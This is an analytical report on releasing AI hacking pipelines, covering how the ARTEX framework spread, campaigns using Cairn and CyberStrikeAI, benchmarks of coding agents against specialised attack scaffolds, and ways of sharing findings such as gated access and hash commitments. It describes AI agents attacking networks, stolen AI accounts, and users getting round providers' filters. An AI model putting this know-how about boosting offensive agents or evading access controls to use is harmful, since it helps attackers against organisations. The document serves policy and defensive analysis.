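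On 5 December a second notice, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), called ARTEX one example of a broader shift. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's current term for AI of any kind. The notice also advised organisations to test their networks automatically, because occasional tests by people only measure how well a network resists attackers who work at human speed. Defenders who take that advice will need software that does much of what ARTEX does.

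### How many copies are running?

Users control ARTEX through a web page, or console, on their own server. Many leave the console open to the internet, and every version has the same small icon, so researchers can find and count the exposed consoles. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code.

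Other counts from the same autumn are much lower, mainly because they cover a single moment instead of six months. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) gives the figure from Censys, a company that maps the internet.

| Source of the count | Period | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, in Lake | Published 5 November | Computers with an exposed console | 1,465 |
| FBI, citing outside researchers | Early November | Exposed consoles | Over 1,600 |
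| Intezer, in The Hacker News | Week ending 24 November | Consoles online that week | About 4,200 |
| Intezer, in The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | Every address where a console ever appeared | 8,427 |

None of these figures is a count of attackers. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a user who moved to a new server appears twice, and many consoles belong to researchers or to testers with permission. But scans can't detect a console behind a firewall, and a careful attacker is more likely than a student to put one there. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of some 1,400 exposed copies sat alongside other malicious tools, but professional testers use many of the same tools, so this doesn't identify the criminals either.

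Intezer also found that the typical console stayed reachable for only eight days, possibly because many users tried ARTEX briefly and gave up. The figure is also partly a result of when the count ended, since about half of all the consoles were still online in the final week and nobody knows how long those lasted.

The count is good evidence that the withdrawal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading. It is weaker evidence that the withdrawal helped it spread, as The Hacker News suggested. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, yet 831 had appeared by 8 October, so the weekly rate was already climbing steeply. Afterwards it rose to between 900 and 1,300, while newspapers and security companies were constantly writing about ARTEX. The rise might have been just as fast, or faster, without the withdrawal.

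The English translation probably mattered more than the removal. By 24 November the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, around ten times the FBI's estimate for the original. Among the consoles whose language Intezer could read, 19% were in English and 80% in Chinese. The ready-made translation saved thousands of people who don't read Chinese from having to get a language model to translate the program.

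### Cairn and CyberStrikeAI

Attackers took up another free framework, Cairn, that summer. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a campaign by Chinese-speaking attackers in August and September. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that they ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access or data at ten.

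The ten out of 19 that Unit 42 reported can't be compared with the nine out of 200 in the ARTEX campaign that CrowdStrike described, because the two firms counted successes differently. CrowdStrike's nine are organisations where the attackers planted malware, while Unit 42's ten include any where attackers only got in or retrieved data. Unit 42 also couldn't link every operation to a particular target, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), so the number of targets could be higher and the success rate lower.

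In a separate Cairn campaign, each successful breach reportedly cost about $50. If that figure excludes failed attempts, the cost was higher, though still tiny compared with a skilled person's wages. Some attackers don't pay for the model. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal other people's access to AI models, then using the stolen accounts to run further attacks. This is a problem for managed access, because a company that vets its customers can still end up serving someone who has stolen a vetted customer's password.

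Unlike the other two, CyberStrikeAI was owned by a company when it was withdrawn. ThreatBook, a Chinese security firm, bought the project in late September 2026 and discontinued the free version in November because attackers were abusing it. By then, people had made more than 1,300 copies, or forks, of the code on GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). ThreatBook said it had permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites, but independent forks remained there.

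CyberStrikeAI's makers had told people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test. They also advertised human oversight and a record of everything the agents did, safeguards much like those NeuroSploit's developer relies on. Such a record doesn't deter attackers who keep it on a private server. The Russian security company Kaspersky found CyberStrikeAI in a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, where the attackers took over whole networks.

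### Why people keep sharing the code

Several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November, and Cox asked them why. One argument was that the code is "already copied everywhere". Another article from the same day, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026), takes its title from a refusal to remove a copy.

Shevlane and Dafoe distrust this kind of reasoning, but it has some force here, since removing one of thousands of unchanged copies would hardly inconvenience anyone. Modified copies can matter more. The English translation opened ARTEX to new users, and forks that people still improve may keep it working with newer models. Someone who translates, updates or simplifies ARTEX has made a new release and should judge it as one.

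ThreatBook also warned that copies from elsewhere may not be safe or reliable. The warning is fair, but it also serves ThreatBook's interest in getting people to stop using a free version of its product. Autumn-27's plan to continue with a closed version raises a similar question about motives. The FBI mentions a commercial version called ARTEX PRO, which Intezer classifies as a renamed fork. Neither the FBI nor Intezer says who earns money from it.

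Open code has also helped defenders somewhat. The shared icon made the count possible. ReversingLabs, a company that analyses malicious software, examined 184 versions that users had built from 11 forks. Two security teams found weaknesses in ARTEX that could let an intended victim hack the attacker (The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026)). But these benefits mostly help people cope with ARTEX, and nobody would have needed them if the code had stayed private.

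Legitimate testing is the larger benefit but is harder to measure. A small company that couldn't afford a professional test might use ARTEX to find its weak points before a criminal did. Some of the 8,427 consoles surely belonged to such users, but no one has published a count of the weaknesses they repaired. Dan Farmer's 1996 survey is a reason not to assume they repaired many.

### What would have happened without the release?

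As with the older hacking tools, the number of attacks involving ARTEX doesn't show how many the release caused, because some of the attackers would have gone ahead anyway. A state-backed group that breaks into foreign ministries could already do so before July 2026. For such a group, ARTEX mainly saves time, and the uplift is the organisations it reached in October that it couldn't have reached by older methods. ARTEX may have made more difference to the Korean thefts if the thieves had few skills of their own. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks, and Italy's national response team makes a similar claim about loosely organised groups. Neither says how many of the attackers were new to this kind of crime.

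Other free frameworks were available. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, lists the same five that CISA named: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. Many users would presumably have picked one of the others if Autumn-27 had never published anything, but ARTEX was the newest framework in Intezer's comparison and by a wide margin the most common. This counts against the defence that one more tool makes no difference when similar ones exist. Users evidently preferred ARTEX, perhaps because it was easier to set up or worked better, although fashion and press coverage could produce the same result.

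In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks said that open-weight models were getting close to the best commercial ones, and that their combination with tools like ARTEX and Cairn was hitting organisations hard. If the models improved during the same months as the frameworks spread, either could have caused a rise in attacks. Experiments are a better way than these attacks to measure how much of an agent's ability comes from the model.

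Following particular groups would give more useful evidence. Investigators who had tracked a gang for years could count how many organisations it attacked each month before and after it adopted ARTEX, and compare the change with that in similar gangs that did not adopt it. They could also record how many of the attackers they identify had no earlier history of attacks. Security companies already hold much of this information, but they also sell protection against these attacks, so it would help if they gave the data to independent researchers.

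### An attack workflow is not quite a discovery workflow

As in the PDF pipeline, a person sets ARTEX's goal, and its agents propose a step, try it, look at the result and choose the next one. But the PDF pipeline is meant to discover something previously unknown about a program used by millions of people. ARTEX users want to get into a particular organisation and can use any weakness that lets them in.

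CISA says that these frameworks let attackers work faster and try more organisations and more routes, but don't change the techniques they use or the vulnerabilities they target. The British cybersecurity agency titled its alert "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster". Most of the weaknesses are mistakes that one organisation has made in setting up its own systems, or flaws that already have a patch. According to the FBI, ARTEX is especially good at finding these weaknesses in neglected places, such as an old website for suppliers.

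The ARTEX case is direct evidence about publishing a workflow for attacking, but only indirect evidence about publishing a workflow for discovery. The findings about how the code spread carry over best. The author couldn't withdraw it, a written condition of use had no visible effect on criminals, and users could connect any model they liked. None of this depends on what kind of weakness the agents look for, so a discovery pipeline on GitHub would probably spread in the same way if it were as easy to use.

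What ARTEX shows about harm is less likely to apply to a pipeline that discovers new flaws. ARTEX works best against organisations that have neglected their settings or passwords, but a new flaw in a popular program exposes everyone who uses it, including organisations that have done nothing wrong. A discovery pipeline could therefore be more dangerous. Its findings are also easier to defend against in one way, because a single maintainer can repair a flaw for all users. With ARTEX, thousands of organisations each have to correct their own settings and passwords, and coordinated disclosure helps little when every victim has a different problem.

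Misuse of a discovery pipeline would also be harder to see than misuse of ARTEX. ARTEX works on live targets, sends them large amounts of suspicious traffic and often leaves its console open to view. John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that the noise may make such attacks easier to detect, though a thief who only needs a few hours may not care. A discovery pipeline can run for weeks on an attacker's own computer, testing a downloaded copy of a program without connecting to anyone else's systems. When the attacker finally uses the flaw, the attack may not reveal whether a person or a pipeline found it. If someone publishes a discovery pipeline and no reports of misuse follow, that will be much weaker evidence that no misuse occurred than it would have been for ARTEX.

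### Releasing systems that also make repairs

The nearest thing to a test of releasing a discovery pipeline came a year earlier. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs and ran the seven finalist teams' systems on them. DARPA announced the results in August 2025.

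Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for such flaws. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The contest itself cost much more. Team Atlanta, a group of university and company researchers, won the first prize of $4 million. Four teams published their systems on the day of the results, and the other three did so later.

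These releases were full discovery pipelines. Their developers published the scaffold and left users to supply a model, while the organisers reported the real flaws privately to the programs' maintainers. Zhang's group later chose the same division for its Android benchmark.

Defenders adopted the systems more slowly than attackers adopted ARTEX. Members of Team Atlanta reported in 2026 that the published systems were largely unusable outside the teams that built them, because they depended on the contest's cloud computers. Trail of Bits, which came second, had prepared a version of its system for an ordinary laptop. Team Atlanta's researchers adapted their system to run elsewhere and then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. This was useful, but much less than Mozilla achieved in a month with a stronger model.

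None of the seven systems is among the five frameworks that CISA named in its alert. This is mildly reassuring, though the list gives only examples, and an attacker who used one of the systems to find a new flaw might go unnoticed. The systems were hard to run, which would have put off attackers as well as maintainers. That protection is weaker now because a coding agent can do much of the tedious work of getting other people's software running.

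Having these systems write patches does little to reduce what an attacker gets. The code is open, so anyone can delete the part that writes patches and keep the part that finds flaws. Even the patches can reveal the flaws, as the React2Shell patch did. The systems' limited scope is a more important safeguard. They look for flaws in source code and stop once they have shown that a flaw is real and written a patch. An attacker would still have to turn the flaw into a working exploit and find a victim, while ARTEX's users can leave those steps to its agents or skip them.

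Repair does increase the benefit to defenders, by shortening the fix lag. In the earlier model of the race to repair, making both sides search ten times faster raised the attackers' chance from 22% to 41%. Suppose that writing the patch takes 10 of the model's 30 days of repair, and that reviewing, distributing and installing it takes the other 20. A system that writes patches instantly would cut the lag to 20 days and the attackers' chance to about 35%. That is still well above the original 22%, because most of the delay comes after the patch is written.

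The gain also depends on whether the patches are correct. A report with a good patch saves a maintainer hours, but one whose patch hides the crash without fixing the flaw may take longer to handle than a report with no patch. A maintainer who runs the system privately can discard bad patches before anyone else has to read them, whereas a stranger who runs it on other people's software may send the maintainers every patch, good or bad.

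## How much does a published pipeline add to a capable AI model?

ARTEX and the AI Cyber Challenge systems do nothing until the user connects a language model. If an ordinary coding agent with a short instruction finds as many flaws with that model as a specialised pipeline does, publishing the pipeline gives an attacker very little. In the best available comparison on short web-hacking tasks, the specialised pipeline led by about 5 to 10 percentage points, and a newer model can add more than that. The advantage seems larger for weaker models and longer tasks, but there is less evidence for this.

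### Ordinary coding agents on a hacking benchmark

Dhakal and colleagues designed their July 2026 study to answer this question. They suspected that earlier papers overestimated how much scaffolds help, because a new scaffold was often introduced together with a newer model. Their baseline was three everyday coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, none of which has components built for hacking. Each agent ran on GPT-5 and attempted all 104 XBOW practice sites twice, with a spending limit of 75 cents a site.

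Codex did best, and the group then compared its results with the published scores of two specialised systems. MAPTA divides the work among three agent roles, and PentestGPT V2 adds 38 tools, a memory and a planned search through possible attacks.

| Agent | Model | Solved in one pass | Solved in at least one of two passes | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | $27.71 |
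| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | Not reported | $21.38 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | $50.49 |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | $69.53 |

When run on the same model as Codex, MAPTA leads it by 9.6 points and PentestGPT V2 by 5.2. Moving Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 adds 25 points. The newer model also had a higher spending limit, but it solved 89 of the 104 sites for 75 cents or less each.

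An attacker can also try twice. Two passes of Codex with GPT-5 solved 81 sites for about $55, while MAPTA solved 80 in one pass for about $21. On these figures, MAPTA's design saved around 33 cents a site. The extra cost of going without it would matter to someone attacking a million websites but would hardly hinder an attack on one.

General-purpose scaffolds differ too. With the same GPT-5 model, Codex solved 70 sites in each pass, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. Codex's lead over each of them is wider than the gap between MAPTA and Codex. So the scaffold matters, but anyone can already get a good general-purpose one, and a published pipeline adds capability only to the extent that it outperforms that.

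The comparison has some weaknesses. Dhakal and colleagues took the specialised systems' scores from other papers instead of rerunning the systems, and they had to repair about 40 of the sites before the tests would work. All the models they used came from OpenAI, which also makes Codex. The 9.6-point and 5.2-point gaps involve two different specialised systems, so the fall from one to the other isn't a trend. The tasks are short, since each involves a single site.

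### Where the 16- to 25-fold gain comes from

Cochise attacks a practice network of Windows servers set up like a small company's badly maintained network, and its makers count how many user accounts it takes over. Happe and colleagues report that Cochise improved 16- to 25-fold with newer models, which suggests a much larger contribution from the model.

Happe and colleagues cite *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026), which reports results for two newer models but not the factor itself. Comparing those results with the pair's first study of the tool, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), gives a rough estimate. In the first study, Cochise ran on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and compromised 11 accounts in six two-hour runs, or about 0.9 an hour. In the later paper, it averaged 15.8 accounts an hour with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 37.8 with Claude Opus 4.7, about 17 and 41 times the original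 rate. Happe and colleagues mention Opus 4.6, not 4.7, which may be why their range stops at 25.

These ratios don't isolate the model's contribution, because the tool changed between the two studies. The first version kept everything it learned in its plan, while the later one stores accounts and other discoveries separately. The number of accounts is also an uneven measure of skill. An agent that takes over a server holding the network's passwords can collect them all at once, so one extra success may multiply the score. The models clearly improved, since both newer ones took over the entire practice network in three of five runs. But the Codex test is better evidence of how much a model adds, because the agent stayed the same in that test.

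Happe and Cito justify releasing Cochise partly by its size, arguing that it is only 630 lines of code and that the ability to attack comes from the models. This is a good argument that the release adds little uplift, since a coding agent could probably write something equivalent in an afternoon. They admit that such readable code also helps criminals, but expect criminals to prefer ready-made attack tools, as the users of ARTEX did.

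### Mako's library of tools

Narisetty and Kore reach nearly the opposite conclusion about Mako, LaunchSafe's website-hacking agent. Mako got a perfect score on the XBOW sites for $478.99, mostly using a cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They write that "capability, not reasoning, is what is scarce". By capability they mean a tool that can carry out the necessary attack, and they think a hard site becomes easy once the agent has that tool and can find it.

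Mako failed to solve one site in 18 turns. The researchers then improved the description of a tool it already had and made the tool better at navigating sites on its own, without adding any new attack. After these changes, Mako solved the site in two turns.

They explain this with a simple formula. If a working tool exists and the agent picks it with probability *p* on each turn, the chance that it has picked the tool within *k* turns is:

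1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an agent has the same chance *p* of succeeding on each turn, it needs 1/*p* turns on average. When *p* is 0.05, the average is 20 turns, and the agent has about a 72% chance of succeeding within 25. If a clearer description raises *p* to 0.5, the average falls to two turns.

The formula assumes a working tool, so it can't show that tools matter more than reasoning. Choosing a tool also takes reasoning, and a better model would presumably choose well more often, which would raise *p* as a clearer description does.

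Narisetty and Kore also point out that Mako needed a median of only two turns for the eight hardest sites, compared with about seven for the rest. But they had been building tools in response to its failures on these same sites, so its quick success there is weak evidence of how it would do on a new one. They also didn't run the same Gemini models without the library, a comparison they would need to support their claim. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took over when the cheaper one was stuck and accounted for 36% of the spending.

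Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 99 of the sites in two passes for about $139 without a security library, so a strong enough model evidently doesn't need one for most of this benchmark. The library may still explain why a cheap model did so well, but outsiders can't check because LaunchSafe keeps its product private. If Narisetty and Kore are right, protecting the library matters much more than protecting the loop that runs it.

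### Harder tasks

A scaffold can help more on longer tasks. Happe and Cito tried mini-SWE-agent, a very small general-purpose agent, on their practice network. It managed the first break-in but didn't take over further machines. They caution that they tried only one combination of agent and model, and they expect agents to need less scaffolding as models improve.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) argues for a much fuller scaffold. It describes a harness, NeuroSploit, that abandons attacks that take too long and keeps a permanent map of what it has learned about a network. These features address two faults of the original Cochise, which pursued dead ends and lost information between its planning and acting parts. The paper credits Cochise only with taking over accounts, but by the time the paper appeared, Cochise had taken over the whole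 practice network with newer models. Better models may therefore already have solved some of the problems the fuller harness was built to fix.

Bajaj and colleagues worked on real software, using general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They found around 200 distinct crashes in the core of Linux, and more than 20 of the flaws behind them have received official catalogue numbers. Their agents did best with a structured workflow of studying a program, choosing where to look, suggesting possible flaws and testing each one. When the researchers simply asked for the flaws in a device's built-in software, the agent mostly guessed.

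This comes from practical experience, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the view that some structure helps. The structure is easy to copy, since the paper explains it in about a page. The models could also sometimes make up for missing parts. The researchers once told an agent to use an analysis program that wasn't running, and it switched to a more basic one and still found problems.

### Smaller and open-weight models

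The strongest results for scaffolds involve weaker models. In netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), Happe describes Incalmo, a system from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. The model gives a general order, such as to scan the network, and Incalmo turns it into detailed commands. With this help, small models succeeded in attacks across several computers where larger models without it failed completely. Happe and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which small models running on the user's own computer gave competitive results. Both studies tested gaining administrator rights on a single Linux machine, and one gave its model extra training for the task, so its result was not due to the scaffold alone.

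In *Claudini*, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, discovered attack algorithms about as good as those of Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's error score on new targets was 0.24 and Opus's was 0.26. The two models had the same library and scoring test but ran in different coding agents. The pipeline wasn't enough for GLM-5.1, another open-weight model, which scored 3.64, worse than an older attack whose settings the team had tuned automatically.

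A scaffold probably helps most when the model is in a middle range of capability, good enough to use the scaffold but not good enough to do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe found a similar middle range among human readers. If this is right, the uplift from a published scaffold can rise and then fall as models improve, even if its code stays the same. An old scaffold may do more damage with each new model, but its release adds only the damage beyond what a plain agent could have done with the same model.

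### Published findings as material for later pipelines

Pipelines also depend on what earlier researchers have published. *Claudini*'s agents got a large advantage from a library of earlier published methods, which suggests that collecting findings in a form an agent can run is a contribution beyond the separate papers.

Bajaj and colleagues used known flaws to find new ones. In one project, AI agents had rewritten 24 widely used software libraries in a safer programming language. The researchers gave another agent details of flaws that people had found in the originals, and a single search found, on average, several of the same flaws in each rewritten library. In their work on devices, they had the agent identify the open-source programs inside and check for publicly known flaws, which often remain when a manufacturer never updates its copy.

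An attacker could run the same searches, but whoever maintains the new version can run them first. An agent can't always use such material well, though. For their Linux exploit, Bajaj and colleagues gave an agent a collection of public and private techniques. It tried relevant ones but often recognized that a technique wouldn't fit only after it failed, while a trained expert could rule it out beforehand.

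Published attack research also reaches models through training, which is slower. For this reason, Patrick Fussell of IBM's X-Force group expects the best new work to become private. He already sees conference speakers describe techniques but leave out the full code. He thinks keeping work private would make techniques stay effective longer and restore some of the gap between professionals and beginners.

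Fussell has no measurements of how much models learn from training on published articles. An agent with internet access can also read an article on the day it appears, so keeping the article out of the training data would achieve little while it stayed public. Keeping the technique secret would work better, at least until someone leaked it, but defenders would lose the same material. A model that has never seen a technique will probably also be worse at recognising it. Fussell accepts some of these drawbacks and expects defenders in trusted groups to get earlier and better information than they do now, but the volunteer maintainer of a small program is unlikely to be in such a group.

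### Gated models and open-weight models

If only a gated model, one whose owner decides who may use it and for what, is good enough for a task, a published scaffold is of little use to anyone the owner turns away, but approved defenders can use it at once. GPT-4 was in roughly this position when Fang's group tested it in 2024. This protection ends when an open-weight model becomes good enough for the task.

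The protection from controlled access also depends on the model's owner refusing harmful requests. Happe and Cito mention controlled access as a growing safeguard against abuse, but both commercial models they tested carried out the attacks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for less than two dollars an hour.

If an open-weight model is good enough for the task, no provider can refuse the user access, so the only thing left to withhold is the rest of the pipeline. Withholding it prevents very little if an ordinary coding agent does just as well with the same model, however dangerous that model is. Releases call for the most caution when they let a weak, freely available model do what it otherwise couldn't. Incalmo's high-level commands do this, and Mako's library would too if it works as its makers say. Criminals who used ARTEX mostly chose small DeepSeek models, so there is demand for tools that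 make weak models more capable.

Happe and Cito point out that concerns about privacy and dependence on foreign companies are pushing organisations towards small models they can run themselves. A scaffold that makes such a model useful would help both a hospital that isn't allowed to send details of its network to an outside company and a thief who wants to avoid a provider's checks.

### An experiment with novices and experts

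These benchmarks measure agents that researchers have set up, so they leave out the people who would download a pipeline. Ease of use, which may have drawn people to ARTEX, wouldn't improve a benchmark score. But it could be most of what a pipeline adds for someone who couldn't have set up an agent themselves.

In a direct test, the organisers would recruit both novices and experienced security testers, and give the pipeline to a random half of each group. Everyone would have the same model, the same budget, an ordinary coding agent and internet access, because an attacker would have these without the release. Those without the pipeline could build their own, since the time a release saves is part of its uplift. Everyone would search isolated copies of the same programs for flaws that no public source describes, and the organisers would confirm each result and record how long it took and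 what it cost. They would run the test twice, once with a gated model and once with an open-weight one.

Suppose 10% of the novices succeeded without the pipeline and 40% with it, while the experts went from 50% to 55%. Releasing the pipeline would then mainly create new attackers, along with new defenders who could never before test their own systems. If the experts gained most instead, the main worry would be that groups already able to break into networks would do so faster.

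If each person attempted one target, a trial would need about 30 people with the pipeline and 30 without it to have a good chance of detecting the novices' gain, and nearly 1,600 in each group to detect the experts' gain. Giving each person several targets would reduce these numbers, but a small trial could still show a large uplift much more easily than it could rule out a modest one. The result would also go out of date, because a better model would improve both the plain coding agent and the pipeline, possibly by different amounts.

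## Can a result be shared or checked without releasing either?

An outside group could test a private pipeline with novices and experts only if its owner agreed. Otherwise, readers have to rely on the owner's claims about what the pipeline can do and what it has found. Checks are scarce even in more open research. Only 38% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with any account of how their makers had checked that the results were new.

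Secrecy also leaves some defenders unprepared. In early December 2026, after the US government warned of new weaknesses in encryption, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had received a briefing but couldn't share all the details (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A bank without a briefing had to guess which of its systems to replace first.

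Several arrangements fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They differ in how much they prove, what they reveal and whom they exclude.

### Managed access to Claude Mythos Preview

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep control of powerful AI models by running them on their own computers and giving people remote access. OpenAI had given up this control over GPT-2 when it released the full model.

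On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software. Anthropic said it charged them $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary. But the partners' head start was short. Happe and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable abilities, in the same month.

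Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with 271 fixes in Firefox 150, and by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairs are good evidence of what the model can do, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. But they don't show how many flaws the model missed or how much of the work people did.

Anthropic's own search of open-source software shows where the process slows down. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results, which on 2 November gave these totals:

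| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so most of the candidates are probably real. But maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and more than 28,000 candidates had not been sent to the firms or to a maintainer. This supports keeping the model restricted, since new users would add findings faster than volunteers could fix them. It also supports giving access to more maintainers, who could check findings in their own code, as Mozilla did.

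The weakest part of the arrangement was the choice of who got access. The 11 partners that Anthropic named at the launch were all American, and most were very large. They included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller competitors didn't get access. A company that writes software for Polish hospitals could benefit from fixes to Firefox or Linux, but couldn't use the model to search its own code.

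In June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations to the about 50 already in the project, subject to security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI took a different approach with its Astra model, which it said had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Restricting one ability shuts out fewer people than restricting the whole model, but because everyone else uses the same model, it relies on the company's filters, which some users will try to get round.

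### Committing to a finding in advance

Researchers can use what cryptographers call a commitment to prove that they had a finding on a certain date without revealing it. They publish a hash of their report, which is a short code computed from its text, and release the report itself later. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check whether it matches the published one.

Suppose the PDF team finds a flaw on line 742 of a 2,000-line file. As a toy hash, they square the line number, divide by 10,007 and keep the remainder. The square of 742 is 550,564, which leaves a remainder of 179, so they publish that. After the repair they reveal the number 742, and anyone can check that it gives 179.

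This toy hash has two faults. The number 9,265 also gives 179, so in a longer file the team could later pretend to have meant a different line. And an attacker can try all 2,000 line numbers in an instant and find that only 742 fits. A real hash function fixes the first fault, because nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash. It doesn't fix the second if the text is easy to guess. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and to reveal that number along with the text. The cryptographer who posted a hash of Anthropic's paper title in November evidently didn't do this, since two AI models guessed the title.

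Anthropic publishes commitments for flaws that nobody has fixed. On 2 November its dashboard listed 7,349 hashes, one for each flaw it had reported or planned to report. Until Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, the public sees only the hash and a date. After that, the entry also shows how serious the flaw is and when the model found it. The program's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends, normally after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, which makes it harder to hide mistakes.

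Attackers learn very little from such a list, but so do other readers. A hash of a false report looks like a hash of a true one, so the commitment proves nothing about the flaw until Anthropic publishes the details. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash, so a sceptic can rely only on the date somebody else first saved a copy of the list. The list also covers less than a fifth of the candidates, so it can't show how often the model is right.

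Publishing hashes would work for pipelines too. LaunchSafe, which keeps its website-hacking agent private, could have published hashes of the agent's code and run logs when it announced its perfect score. A reviewer given access a year later could confirm that the files had not changed. But LaunchSafe would also have had to promise a date for that review, because otherwise it could withhold the files indefinitely.

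### Proving that a finding exists

A demonstration can convince people without the wait. To test LaunchSafe's claim, outsiders could build new vulnerable websites, hide a secret string in each, and ask the company to send the strings back. The company would keep its agent private, and the outsiders would learn whether it works on sites it has never seen. Similarly, someone who claims to have broken a signature scheme can sign a message that only the owner of a particular key should be able to sign.

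Others can check an attack by running it only if it is practical to run. Green explains that one of Anthropic's July attacks, on a weaker version of the HAWK signature scheme, takes a few hours, so anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys. The faster attack on simplified AES is much harder to check. Researchers can instead write the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, but human experts may still have to check that the theorem in Lean matches the researchers' claim.

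A zero-knowledge proof goes further, by showing that a statement is true without revealing why. A small example uses remainders after division by 23. Multiplying seven 2s together gives 128, which leaves 13. Suppose that everyone knows the 13, but only Alice knows that the exponent is 7. She can convince Bob that she knows it as follows:

1. Alice picks a random number, say 4, and sends Bob 2⁴, which is 16.
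2. Bob replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. Alice multiplies her secret by the challenge and adds her random number, which gives 7 × 3 + 4 = 25. She divides by 11, because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, and sends the remainder, 3.
4. Bob checks that 2³ leaves the same remainder as 16 × 13³. Both leave 8.

Bob learns nothing about the 7 from Alice's answer, because her random number hides it. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for only one of the 11 challenges, and would have one chance in 121 of passing two rounds. Bob could find a secret this small by trial and error, so real systems use enormous numbers.

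Some zero-knowledge proofs can show that a public checking program accepts a secret input. Earlier in 2026, Google's quantum-computing researchers used one to support an estimate of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography. They had designed a more efficient quantum circuit, the series of operations the machine would carry out. They withheld it but published a proof that they had a circuit of the stated size that gave correct answers on test inputs.

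This is a good way to share such an estimate, because people planning new encryption need to know the size of the machine but don't need the circuit. But the proof covers only what the checking program tests, which doesn't include the reliability of future quantum hardware, and that also affects the estimate. A mistake in the checking program could also allow a false claim to pass. Everyone can check the result, but other researchers can't learn from the circuit or improve it.

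The statement being proved also reveals information. To prove that they had an attack on a particular encryption method, researchers would have to name the method and say how much computation the attack required. They could make a vaguer claim, such as having an attack on one of five listed methods, but rivals would then have the list. Proving that an AI pipeline had made the discovery would be harder still, because the proof would have to cover the model's own enormous computation.

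### Announcing only that a weakness exists

Anthropic and OpenAI revealed even less in their joint statement of 5 December. Other cryptographic discoveries by AI that year came with far more detail:

| Date in 2026 | Discoverer | Affected cryptography | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic | HAWK and simplified AES, neither in use | The algorithms and the attacks |
| November | Google DeepMind | Old 1024-bit RSA keys | The affected key length, and that longer keys were safe |
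| 30 November | Anthropic | The mathematics behind new post-quantum standards | A full paper, with no practical attack |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Some cryptography in use | That weaknesses exist, and that the new standards don't share them |

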